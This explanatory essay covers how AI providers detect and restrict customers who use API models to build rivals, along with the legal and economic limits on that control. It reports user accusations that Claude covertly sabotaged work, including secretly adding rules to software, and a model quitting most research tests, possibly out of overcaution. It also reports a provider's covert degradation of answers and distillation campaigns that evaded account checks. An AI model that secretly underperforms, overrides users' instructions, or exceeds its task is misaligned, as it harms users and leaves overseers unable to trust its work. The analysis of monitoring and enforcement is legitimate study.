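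The legal-software firm could not show that refusing to supply it with labels for old contracts harms competition, because a weaker model could produce them and a document classifier poses little competitive threat. But Article 102 also forbids unfair trading conditions, and European courts have asked whether a dominant firm's terms go further than its legitimate aims require. The legal-software firm could argue that a ban on training any AI system goes further than necessary when it covers a tool that cannot replace the provider's model. If that argument succeeded, the provider would have to narrow the clause for every customer in the EU.

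As in America, a provider could weaken all these claims by never selling its best model through the API. *Bronner* would then apply to that model, so the coding-tool firm might have a strong claim to the model the provider already sells but none to the next one.

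## What a provider can enforce without a court

A provider that sells API access can refuse to open an account, study the requests an account sends, close the account, or change what the model returns, all without going to court. These measures largely determine whether the provider can tell forbidden use from permitted use (premise 3) and penalize customers enough to deter them (premise 4). The simplest measures control who gets an account, while the most far-reaching change the model itself and also affect customers who have done nothing wrong.

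### Identity checks and regional bans

A provider can ask a new customer for its name, its payment details and sometimes an official document. Since April 2025 OpenAI has required organisations to verify themselves with a government ID before using some of its most advanced models through the API. Each ID can verify only one organisation every 90 days, which makes it slower to open accounts in bulk.

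A provider can refuse to serve entire countries. Anthropic does not sell commercial access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere, and gives national security as the reason. In September 2025 it extended its restrictions to companies more than half owned by entities in regions it does not serve. A provider can enforce this kind of ban without knowing what a customer is building, so the ban excludes a Chinese hospital as well as a Chinese AI laboratory.

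These checks identify who opened an account, but not who is using it. Anthropic describes commercial proxy services that open large numbers of accounts and resell access to people it would refuse. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Whenever Anthropic banned one account, another replaced it. The networks also used cloud companies that sell Claude, so Anthropic could not have stopped them by monitoring only its own API. In February 2026, OpenAI told a US House committee that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had reached its models through third parties that hid where the requests came from.

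Anthropic responded by tightening verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes people most often abused to set up fraudulent accounts. Better checks make fraud harder, but they don't stop a new laboratory from registering under its own name in a country the provider serves.

### What monitoring can detect

Once an account is open, the provider can look for suspicious patterns in its requests, since a single request rarely reveals much. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. Any business might send such a prompt, but the requests became suspicious when variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

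The provider therefore has to connect accounts as well as read prompts. The 16 million exchanges Anthropic reported in February 2026 came to about 700 per account, which a busy programmer could send in a few weeks. DeepSeek's accounts stood out because they shared payment methods and sent similar requests at coordinated times. Anthropic says it used request metadata, the technical information attached to each request, to identify particular DeepSeek researchers, and that metadata also matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. For MiniMax, it compared the timing of the requests with the company's published product plans.

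Anthropic published its conclusions but not the logs behind them, so outsiders have to take much of this on trust. Other companies provide some support. Anthropic says that in some cases industry partners saw the same actors on their own platforms, and OpenAI has made its own accusation against Moonshot.

Detection may come too late. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, but the campaign still produced more than 13 million exchanges. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

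Monitoring of this kind depends on stored data. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it began requiring customers to let it keep all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, including traffic through other companies' clouds. It said this would help it find attacks spread across many requests and reduce false alarms. Some business customers don't want a supplier to keep their data. According to *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for the model's November successor, the company is preparing a system that monitors prompts and responses stored on the customer's own infrastructure. Until that system is available, eligible customers can keep using the model with no data retention. Anthropic can still screen their requests one at a time, but it is much less likely to spot a pattern that develops over weeks.

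A provider's logs don't record what a customer does with an answer after receiving it, but the provider can sometimes look for traces in a model the customer trains. One method is to watermark the outputs by slightly favouring certain words in a pattern that readers don't notice but a statistical test can find. In 2024 Tom Sander and colleagues showed that a model trained on watermarked text picks up some of the pattern, which they could detect with high confidence even when only 5% of the training text was watermarked. Rewriting the text before training weakens the signal, and the method can't detect customers who used the provider's model only to fix their code.

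### Why most alarms are false

Few customers build rival models, so even an accurate detector will mostly flag innocent customers. Suppose a provider has 100,000 business customers and 20 of them are using its model to build a competitor. If its detector catches 90% of those 20 and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, it will flag 18 offenders and about 1,000 innocent customers, so fewer than 2% of the flagged customers will have broken the rules.

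More generally, let b be the share of customers who break the rule, s the share of them that the detector catches, and f the share of innocent customers it wrongly flags. The chance that a flagged customer has broken the rule is:

(b × s) ÷ (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

When b is very small, catching more offenders barely raises the share of alarms that are correct. If the detector caught all 20, that share would rise only from 1.8% to 2.0%. Cutting the proportion of innocent customers it flags from 1% to 0.01% would instead raise the share from 1.8% to about 64%, because the detector would then flag only ten of them.

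A second check also helps. If the provider examined how the flagged accounts paid and when they sent requests, and this check caught 90% of the remaining offenders while clearing 95% of the innocent, about 16 offenders and 50 innocent customers would still be flagged. This calculation assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, but a university group training a small language model might look suspicious on both.

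The harm from false alarms depends on what the provider does next. If it closed every flagged account automatically and each customer paid $50,000 a year, it would lose about $50 million a year in revenue from innocent customers. If an employee spent two hours reviewing each account first, the work would take about 2,000 hours, roughly one person's working year, which a large provider could easily afford. False alarms are therefore a much stronger reason to avoid automatic punishment than to avoid monitoring.

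### Closing accounts

A provider can close an account quickly, and doesn't always need to detect anything first. In early June 2025 Varun Mohan, then chief executive of the coding-tool company Windsurf, said Anthropic had cut off nearly all of Windsurf's direct capacity for its Claude 3 models with less than five days' notice. Windsurf had wanted to pay for the full capacity. At the time, news organisations reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion.

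Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, said it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI. He also said Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to save it for customers it expected to work with for a long time. Neither reason involved a breach by Windsurf. Windsurf's users could still connect their own Anthropic accounts, so the cut-off made Claude less convenient and more expensive but did not remove it. After the OpenAI deal collapsed in July, another AI company, Cognition, bought Windsurf, and Anthropic restored Windsurf's access.

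Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude in August 2025, saying that OpenAI's use of Claude before the launch of GPT-5 directly violated its terms. OpenAI replied that testing other companies' systems was standard in the industry, to measure progress and improve safety. It called the decision disappointing, since its own API remained open to Anthropic. Anthropic said it would continue to give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety tests.

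Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed more about how to classify what OpenAI had done than about the facts. An engineer might ask Claude and an unreleased model to write the same program, then compare the results. The comparison is evaluation if it goes into a safety report, but it is also product development if the engineer uses it to decide what to fix before launch. The requests would look the same in Anthropic's logs either way, so a provider that wants to allow evaluation but forbid product development has to rely partly on the customer's word.

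Closing an account stops future requests, but the customer keeps the outputs and whatever it has learned from them. OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, about a week after losing access to Claude. Losing access does the most harm to a company that needs the model every day to serve its users, as Windsurf did, and the least to one that has finished its research.

### Hiding a model's reasoning

Many recent models write out a long series of intermediate steps before they answer. A new model trained on these steps can learn much more than one trained only on the final answers. The answer to a difficult geometry problem may be a single number, while the steps show which theorem the original model tried first, where it made a mistake and how it recovered.

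When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it showed users a summary of the model's reasoning and hid the full version, citing competitive advantage as one of its reasons. Other providers have since hidden some or all of their models' reasoning. Hiding the reasoning prevents the simplest kind of copying and doesn't require the provider to identify the copier.

But a customer can still ask for a new explanation. Anthropic says that DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a completed answer and write it out step by step. That explanation may differ from Claude's original reasoning, but it can still be useful for training. Moonshot later tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria, for which it needed the grades more than the reasoning.

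Honest customers also lose information. A bank that wants to know why a model flagged a payment gets a summary that may leave out the step where the model went wrong. The new laboratory loses very little, because it wants working code.

### Routing requests to a weaker model

A provider can also keep an account open but answer some of its requests with a less capable model. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on June 9, 2026, does this using classifiers, separate AI systems that examine requests. At launch, Anthropic described classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. If a classifier flagged a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead, and the user saw a notice.

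Anthropic said that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and admitted that the classifiers would sometimes catch harmless requests. The rate can be much higher for some kinds of work. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of practical tasks done by typing commands to a computer, 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts triggered a safety refusal and continued with Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its technical report on the model.

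A diverted customer loses more on harder tasks. Fable 5 scored 84.3% on that test, including the diverted attempts. Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5 but with some safeguards lifted for approved partners, scored 88.0%, and Opus 4.8 scored 82.7%. A customer with routine work might hardly notice the difference. On the hardest tasks in FrontierCode, a test based on real changes to open-source software, Fable 5 scored 29.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 13.4%.

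Routing is a milder penalty than closing an account, so the provider can tolerate more mistakes. A wrongly flagged customer gets a weaker answer and can complain. But a customer that is breaking the rules can also learn from the notice which of its requests the provider has recognised.

### The hidden limits in Fable 5

Anthropic initially tried to avoid giving competitors that information. The first version of the system card described further limits on requests about developing frontier language models. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the paragraph, which Anthropic has since replaced. The original paragraph gave three examples of work the limits targeted: building the software for pretraining (the first and largest stage of training), building the systems that spread training across many computers, and designing AI chips.

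Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but less well, and Anthropic would not tell the user. The paragraph named three methods. Prompt modification changes the text the model receives. Steering vectors are sets of numbers added to the model's internal calculations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small number of parameters and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. These figures do not measure how many of the interventions would be justified.

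In the system card, Anthropic gives a safety reason for the limits, saying it worries about speeding up other developers that might build equally dangerous systems without comparable safeguards. It adds that its terms already forbid using Claude to develop competing models, and that technical enforcement avoids "accelerating the actors most willing to violate these terms". The limits therefore also served its commercial interests. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of the system card on the forum LessWrong, calls even a purely competitive motive legitimate but the secrecy a serious mistake.

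Researchers noticed the paragraph within hours of the release. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to a leading model for his work in an underhand way. Behnam Neyshabur, who had helped lead Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, feared that the limits would make the model less helpful for work on AI for medical research. Anthropic had said the limits would not affect the vast majority of coding work, but a researcher who got a poor answer could not check whether a limit was responsible.

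Anthropic reversed the policy the day after the launch. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, reproduces its explanation that a visible safeguard takes time to build because it has to withstand people probing it for weak points. Anthropic thought it could target a hidden safeguard more narrowly, which would let it release the model quickly with very few false positives. It called this the wrong trade-off and apologised.

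The restriction stayed. In Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 now answered flagged requests and the user saw a notice. On the API, Anthropic blocked flagged requests by default and returned a reason, though developers could have another model answer them. Anthropic told Goldman that users might see more false positives while it refined the new classifiers. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to stop restricting this kind of work altogether.

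Anthropic's technical argument for secrecy has some merit, because a competitor that never sees a refusal can't easily learn how to avoid one. But secrecy also hides the provider's mistakes from the users best placed to report them. If a hidden limit wrongly weakened answers about hospital software, users would probably blame the model, and few would report the real cause to Anthropic. Early prototypes of the hidden limits also caused repeated failures in the model's reasoning, according to the revised system card.

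### Whether undisclosed weakening is deceptive

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids "unfair or deceptive" commercial practices. The FTC's 1983 policy statement treats a practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably and if the misleading point is material, meaning that it would probably affect what they buy or do. An omission can also be deceptive. The FTC has brought cases on behalf of small businesses, so an API customer isn't excluded just because it is a company.

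Two settlements suggest that a reasonable purpose doesn't protect a company that hides a loss of performance from paying customers, though neither decided the legal question. AT&T sold phone plans with "unlimited" data but sharply slowed customers' connections after they used more than a certain amount in a month. The FTC sued in 2014, alleging that AT&T had not adequately disclosed this, and AT&T paid $60 million to settle in 2019. Apple faced similar complaints after it admitted in 2017 that its software slowed iPhones with ageing batteries. Apple said it did this to stop the phones from shutting down unexpectedly, but in 2020 it agreed to pay $113 million to more than 30 states.

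A complaint about Fable 5's original limits would probably begin with Anthropic's launch announcement. In it, Anthropic described three kinds of classifier and promised to inform users whenever one sent a request to Opus 4.8. Anthropic also said that in sessions without such a switch, Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5. A customer could argue that the announcement led it to expect that any answer without a notice was the best the model could produce. Because of the hidden limits, that expectation was wrong for a small number of requests.

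Anthropic could reply that it had disclosed the limits in the system card on the same day and that they affected very little traffic. The disclosure helps less than it seems to, because American regulators don't usually let a company correct a misleading announcement in a document few customers will read. The small share of traffic matters more to the size of the harm than to whether a particular customer was misled. Anthropic's best defence is probably that it dropped the policy within days, before the limits could have done many customers much harm.

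A provider that said nothing about performance would be harder to accuse of deception. International Harvester had not adequately warned farmers that fuel could spurt out of its tractors. In a 1984 decision, the FTC held that pure silence was not deceptive in that case. But it found the silence unfair, because it caused substantial harm that customers could not reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighed. A customer that doesn't know a provider has weakened its model's answers can't avoid the harm either.

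A clear notice at sign-up would remove much of this legal risk. The provider could state that it may reduce the model's performance, without telling the customer each time, when the model is used to develop competing models. An AI laboratory that used the model for that purpose anyway could hardly claim to have been misled. A hospital would have a better complaint if a classifier mistook it for an AI laboratory, because it had no reason to think the notice applied to it.

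Private customers can't sue under the federal law, but state laws may help them. California lets people who have lost money through an unfair or deceptive practice seek repayment and a court order to stop it. A customer that spent $30,000 on weakened answers might recover part of that sum. To recover the cost of a failed training run, the customer would need a different claim, such as fraud, and the provider would probably point to the limits on liability in its contract. In the EU, the main directive on unfair commercial practices protects consumers but not businesses. A rival that found a dominant provider secretly weakening the service it bought might have a better claim under competition law, where it could argue that the provider was supplying it on unfair conditions.

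### Abilities held back in Fable 5.2

With Claude Fable 5.2, released on November 9, 2026, Anthropic restricted the model itself. It said it had limited progress in specific research abilities that would most directly speed up AI development, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic否认Claude受过破坏工作训练* (2026), a Chinese article based on a TechCrunch report. Unlike a classifier, which has to recognise each forbidden request, a limit from training applies no matter who asks or how they phrase the question, so opening a new account doesn't restore the missing ability.

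Because the limit applies to everyone, it also affects academic researchers and companies that train models for their own use. It affects the provider's own staff too, unless the provider keeps a separate version for them. This could be a significant loss. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3.

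A provider can't easily hold back frontier research skills without weakening its model at ordinary machine learning. Anthropic still advertises Fable 5.2 for improving machine-learning models through repeated experiments, and says it can run ablations, which remove one part of a system at a time to see what each contributes. A hospital improving an image classifier and a laboratory designing a frontier model both need this skill.

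The evidence on how much Anthropic held back is mixed. METR (2026) tested an early version of Mythos 5.2, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 but looser safeguards. It concluded that the model was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, based mainly on a version of the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible. METR thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text, and the released model may differ from the version METR tested in September. Even so, the model had clearly improved at one kind of AI research.

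Kowalski (2026), in *Anthropic Denies Claude Sabotages Work*, cites a different result from Anthropic's system card for the new models, in which Mythos 5.2 quit without running an experiment in 63% of a set of research tests. The training limits could have caused this, but a model might also stop because it is too cautious or misjudges the task as impossible. The score alone can't show which explanation is right, because a model that declines a task gets the same zero as one that can't do it. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested several companies' public models and also concluded, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that abilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure.

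Customers have the same difficulty. In late November several users accused Claude of sabotaging their work. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Denies Claims That Claude is Trained To Sabotage Work* (2026) notes that the complaints covered a range of uses, including AI research. Pietro Schirano, a start-up founder, claimed that Claude tried to undermine AI research at every stage. Another complaint had little to do with frontier AI. Jake Kozloski, who runs a dating company, said Claude had secretly added rules to the company's matching software to ignore users' preferences about skin colour.

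Edwin Arbus of Anthropic's communications team denied that the company had trained Claude to sabotage work. He said the changes in 5.2 limited what the model could do but did not make it secretly damage a project. He attributed some of the behaviour to excessive caution, saying Claude held too rigidly to rules it had set for itself during long tasks. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic had seen the same problem in models without the new training changes.

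Some of the accusers relied on Claude's admissions, which are poor evidence. Drew Breunig, who founded the software company Cmpnd, pointed out that models nearly always apologise when users challenge them, even if they made the right choice. A controlled test would be more convincing. A customer could give the model the same 200 programming problems twice, describing them once as part of a hospital project and once as part of a rival frontier model. If the success rate were 80% with the first description and 50% with the second, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance. This test could reveal a hidden limit that depends on the customer's purpose, like the original limits in Fable 5, but not an ability that the provider had held back in training, because the model would then do equally badly under both descriptions.

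### The three test customers

The legal-software firm's 50,000 similar requests are easy to notice and easy to mistake for distillation, but they come from one named account and ask for labels of one or two words. An automatic system might flag the account, while an employee who reviewed it would probably understand the project within minutes. Routing the requests to a weaker model would barely hurt the firm, since a weaker model can tell a lease from a loan. Closing the account would hurt more if the firm also used the provider's model to draft contracts, but the provider would lose a good customer to stop a harmless classifier.

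Premise 3 holds for the coding-tool firm because it advertises what it sells. Premise 4 also holds, at least in the short run, because a firm that loses its model with five days' notice may have to rebuild its product while its users complain. The firm also passes on requests from thousands of programmers, a few of whom may be building AI models. The provider's classifiers may therefore flag requests that the firm did not write and whose purpose it does not know, and the firm's users may conclude that the coding tool is unreliable.

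The new laboratory asks the provider's model only for help with its code. Training on the model's outputs would leave more evidence: millions of requests aimed at particular abilities, perhaps coordinated accounts, and possibly a watermark in the laboratory's own model. A coding request about spreading a training run across 10,000 chips would stand out, because few other customers do such work. But most of the laboratory's requests, such as fixing a file that loads data or speeding up a slow test, look like those of any software company. If one request in 20 revealed the laboratory's purpose, the provider could route that one to a weaker model, but its best model would still answer the other 19.

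Suppose the provider's help is worth $20 million to the laboratory, the chance of detection is one in five, and losing the account would cost the laboratory $5 million in delays. Its expected loss is $1 million, so the threat of losing the account doesn't deter it. With the same chance of detection, the loss would have to exceed $100 million to deter it. A limit built into the model instead reduces the gain. If the model lacks certain research skills and its help is worth only $12 million as a result, the laboratory loses $8 million of benefit even if the provider never finds out what it is building. A university that needs the same skills loses them too, although the provider has no reason to restrict it.

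## How competition between providers weakens control

A provider that can lawfully forbid a use, detect it and punish it still needs customers to accept its terms. Customers can switch if another company sells a similar model without the restriction. Premise 5, that the customer cannot get similar capability elsewhere, is false today for most companies that build applications. It is closer to true for a laboratory that wants to build a rival model, because the leading providers all restrict that.

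### How much restriction a customer will accept

Suppose a customer uses one provider's model and could switch to another's. Over the next year, the first model would be worth v1 to the customer and cost p1, and the second would be worth v2 and cost p2. The first provider imposes a restriction that would cost the customer r, such as the lost profit from a product the customer has to give up. The second provider imposes none, but switching to it would cost s.

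If the customer thinks only about money, it stays as long as its gain from the first model, v1 − p1 − r, is at least as large as its gain from the second, v2 − p2 − s. It therefore accepts the restriction while:

r ≤ (v1 − p1) − (v2 − p2) + s

Say the two models cost the same and the first is worth $10 million to the customer. Switching would cost $0.4 million, roughly the pay of eight engineers for three months. If the second model is worth $9 million, the provider can impose a restriction that costs the customer at most $1.4 million. If the second model is worth only $5 million, the limit rises to $5.4 million.

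The provider can also use its lead to charge more, but a higher price reduces the restriction the customer will accept. If the provider raised its price by $1 million in the first case, the customer would accept a restriction costing only $0.4 million. With no alternative supplier, the limit on the restriction's cost would be v1 − p1, because above that the customer would do better without any model.

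The same clause can cost one customer far more than another. The legal-software firm loses little from a ban on training a classifier, since a weaker model could supply the labels. But a ban on competing products costs the coding-tool firm everything it earns from the model, so it will leave for any other model that is still profitable after switching costs.

### The gap between the leading models

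The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, is a rough guide to the difference between v1 and v2. The research group Epoch AI gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April 2026, a score of 159.4. Google's best model at the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 156.6, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 156.2. Epoch AI found that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a three-point gap is less than three months of progress. The margins of error on the three scores also overlapped.

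The leaders stayed close as they released new models. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 led 167 to 164. Both companies released successors in November, and in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) placed the new models at the top of the index, roughly level.

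However, index scores don't measure how much money a model is worth to a customer. Hong also gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the group sets for its employees. A customer gains little from the better of two models if both fail at a job, but a few points on an index could be worth millions if the better model just manages a job that the other can't do.

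The best model also depends on the customer's business. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested models on 206 tasks from fields such as law, finance and chip design. They ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but found it weak at software engineering. The coding-tool firm might therefore see Anthropic as well ahead, while the legal-software firm might see no reason to prefer it.

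### Prices and market shares

Anthropic already charges more for its lead over other models. According to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*, Fable 5.2 has the highest score of 74 comparable models, 65 against a median of 40. It costs $8 per million input tokens (pieces of text somewhat shorter than a word) and $40 per million output tokens, compared with medians of $2 and $10.

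Suppose a customer sends 100 billion tokens a year and receives 20 billion. It would pay $1.6 million for Fable 5.2 and $0.4 million for a model at the median price. If Fable 5.2 is worth $10 million to this customer, the cheaper model $9 million and switching costs $0.4 million, the most that Anthropic can impose is:

(10 − 1.6) − (9 − 0.4) + 0.4 = $0.2 million

Anthropic could otherwise have imposed restrictions that cost the customer up to $1.4 million, but its higher price already takes up $1.2 million of that, leaving $200,000. The difference in cost could be larger, because Fable 5.2 wrote almost four times as much as the median model in Artificial Analysis's tests. It could be smaller for a customer that sends the same text repeatedly, because Anthropic heavily discounts repeated input.

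Estimates of market share differ on which provider leads. Menlo Ventures' figures for the end of 2025 put Anthropic first, with 40% of the enterprise market. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), gives OpenAI about 56% of large companies' spending on models. Part of the difference may come from who was surveyed. The a16z survey covered 100 executives at companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast*. Each firm has also invested in the provider it ranks first.

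Both sources show market shares changing quickly. According to Menlo's figures, reported by BigDATAwire, OpenAI's share fell from 50% in 2023 to 25% by mid-2025, when Anthropic had 32% and Google 20%. This suggests that customers were not firmly locked in, but spending was growing so fast that Anthropic could have gained much of its share from new projects, without any customers leaving OpenAI.

There are still few strong suppliers. The Information's *Anthropic and OpenAI’s Share of AI Startup Revenues Rises to 89%* shows how far the two companies lead other AI start-ups in revenue. Google isn't a start-up, so the figure excludes their strongest competitor.

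### Using several suppliers at once

Many companies already pay more than one provider. In a panel of about 1,000 companies that a16z cites, around 85% used OpenAI and nearly 55% used Anthropic, so at least about 40% must have used both. SaaStr's *Who's winning enterprise AI now* calls dependence on a single model a liability when a company is buying AI.

A customer with two suppliers can escape a restriction by moving only the forbidden project from one to the other. Suppose the project is worth $1 million with the first provider's model and $0.9 million with the second's. If the prices are equal and the second provider allows the project, the first provider's ban costs the customer just $0.1 million. The customer still builds the project, and the first provider loses the revenue from it.

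The panel includes applications as well as API access, so some of these companies may give ChatGPT to their office staff and Claude to their programmers. They would still have to rewrite and retest software before one model could replace the other. But they have already signed contracts with both suppliers and checked their security, which removes some of the delay in switching.

Direct measurements of switching costs are scarce. In Menlo's mid-2025 survey, only 11% of respondents had changed provider over the previous year, while 66% had upgraded to a newer model from their existing provider. The low rate of switching could reflect high switching costs, but it could equally mean that customers were satisfied or that their provider soon matched whatever competitors released. A better test would measure how many customers left after one provider raised its price or tightened its terms while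 the others kept theirs unchanged.

Long-running agents probably make it harder to switch providers. A company that uses a model to answer single questions can replace it and compare the answers within days. But if the model carries out 40 steps in sequence, using instructions that engineers have adjusted over months, a replacement that behaves slightly differently at step 12 may ruin all the later steps.

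### Customers that moved

A few customers have responded publicly when a supplier restricted them or entered their market. When Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's Claude capacity in June 2025, Windsurf, which already had its own coding model, offered its users Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at a discount. The company stayed in business, but some users left or connected their own Anthropic accounts because they preferred Claude.

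xAI had a similar experience in January 2026, when it lost the use of Claude through Cursor. Tony Wu, one of its founders, told staff that productivity would suffer but that the loss would push xAI to develop its own coding models. Even a company with a frontier model expected to be worse off, at least for a while.

Cursor went beyond finding another supplier and built its own coding model, Composer. The second version, released in March 2026, started from Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5, so Cursor did not have to train a large model from scratch, and Moonshot could not withdraw the weights later. Cursor also kept offering Claude, so it gained a fallback without giving up the model many of its users wanted.

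Figma's withdrawal from the Claude Design launch was part of a wider break with Anthropic. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's product chief, Mike Krieger, left Figma's board. Figma's chief executive, Dylan Field, publicly accused Anthropic of a lack of candour. However, ending a partnership is a smaller step than ceasing to use a model, and the launch went ahead without Figma.

These cases show that customers can move, but not that the threat of their leaving restrains a provider much. The Decoder reports that by June 2026 Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown fivefold in five months to nearly $50 billion, while some of its best-known customers were complaining. One explanation, based on the formula, is that most customers never wanted to build anything that competed with Anthropic, so the clause didn't affect them, and a better model was reason enough to stay.

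### When every provider has a similar clause

So far the second provider has imposed no restriction. If it imposes one too, costing the customer r2, the customer compares v1 − p1 − r1 with v2 − p2 − r2 − s. It stays with the first provider as long as:

r1 − r2 ≤ (v1 − p1) − (v2 − p2) + s

Competition now limits only how much stricter one provider can be than the other. Suppose a ban on building rival models costs the new laboratory $6 million, and the right-hand side is still $1.4 million. The laboratory leaves if only the first provider has the ban, but if both have it, r1 − r2 is zero and the laboratory has no reason to move. A third provider with the same ban would not help the laboratory.

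The coding-tool firm is in a much better position. Anthropic's clause appears to cover the firm's product, but OpenAI's and Google's clauses restrict only competing models. As long as OpenAI or Google offers a good enough model and wants the firm's business, the firm can switch providers.

No leading provider drops its ban on competing models to attract laboratories, and the gain from doing so would be small. If a laboratory would pay a provider $5 million a year and its finished model would take $50 million a year in sales from that provider, the provider loses by supplying it, whatever its competitors do. The calculation is different for a company that earns little from API sales or wants its models to spread. This may help explain why the companies that let others train on their models' outputs, such as DeepSeek, have mostly been those that publish their weights.

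### Open-weight models as the alternative

A laboratory that wants to avoid the ban therefore needs an open-weight model whose licence permits the work, or a model of its own. Suppose an open-weight model would be worth $7 million to the laboratory and would cost as much to run as the first provider's model costs to rent, but moving would cost $1 million because the laboratory would have to set up its own servers. The leading providers together could then impose restrictions that cost the laboratory at most $4 million before it left. The ban would cost it $6 million, so it leaves. If the open-weight model were worth only $4 million, the limit would be $7 million, and the laboratory would do better to accept the ban and give up its plan.

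How close open-weight models are to the frontier depends on the measure used. The estimates in the table come from different dates and tests.

| Source | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Overall capability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall capability | 4 months, or 8 index points |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
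| *How far behind are open models* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

The Epoch AI figures come from *Open-weight models*, and the last two rows come from *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks posted on the forum LessWrong. Developers can't see the questions in a private benchmark, so they can't train for them, deliberately or by accident. The longer lag on private benchmarks suggests that public scores overstate the abilities of open-weight models. A laboratory's own training code is more like a private benchmark, since no developer has trained a model on it.

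A lag in months can also understate the gap in ability. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index in April 2026, about five months after Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 153.5. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored almost eight points more than Kimi. At the usual pace of 14 points a year, eight points is about seven months of progress. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, found the same pattern in June on another index. The open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching a closed model that was 3.4 months older, but the best closed model by then scored 60.

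Moonshot narrowed the gap in July with Kimi K3. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counts 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published with the model. Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Moonshot chose the benchmarks, so they probably favor its model. Even so, a laboratory whose requests Anthropic diverted from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 could have downloaded Kimi K3, which was about as good as Opus 4.8.

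A model six months behind the frontier is a good substitute for the newest models in fixing bugs and writing tests. A laboratory could use it for a project that the leading providers forbid and keep its accounts with them for everything else. The lag matters more for work that only the newest models can do, such as running long research projects with little supervision.

Open-weight models help customers avoid providers' restrictions, but the supply of good ones also depends partly on how well those restrictions are enforced. Anthropic and OpenAI allege that Moonshot and other Chinese developers distilled American models. If that is true and the American providers manage to stop it, the next open-weight models may be further behind. Meta's release of Muse Spark Open in October makes customers less dependent on Chinese companies for open-weight models. But Meta, like any developer, can decide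 not to publish its next model.

### Similar clauses and agreements

Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, but not matching decisions that companies make separately. In *Brooke Group v. Brown & Williamson* (1993), the US Supreme Court described how firms in a concentrated market may keep prices high just by watching one another, which it said is "not in itself unlawful". In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Court threw out a complaint that telephone companies had conspired to stay out of one another's territories, because it described parallel conduct that each company could have chosen by itself.

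The providers appear to have adopted their competing-use clauses separately, since each has its own reason to keep a competitor from using its model, and the clauses differ in wording and scope. To prove that the companies agreed on these bans, a plaintiff would need more evidence, such as messages in which they promised one another to keep them.

A court can find an agreement even if the companies signed nothing. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the manager of a group of cinemas wrote to eight film distributors, naming all of them in each letter, and asked them to impose the same terms on competing cinemas, which they did. The Supreme Court held that knowing the plan involved joint action and going along with it was enough to make the distributors part of an agreement.

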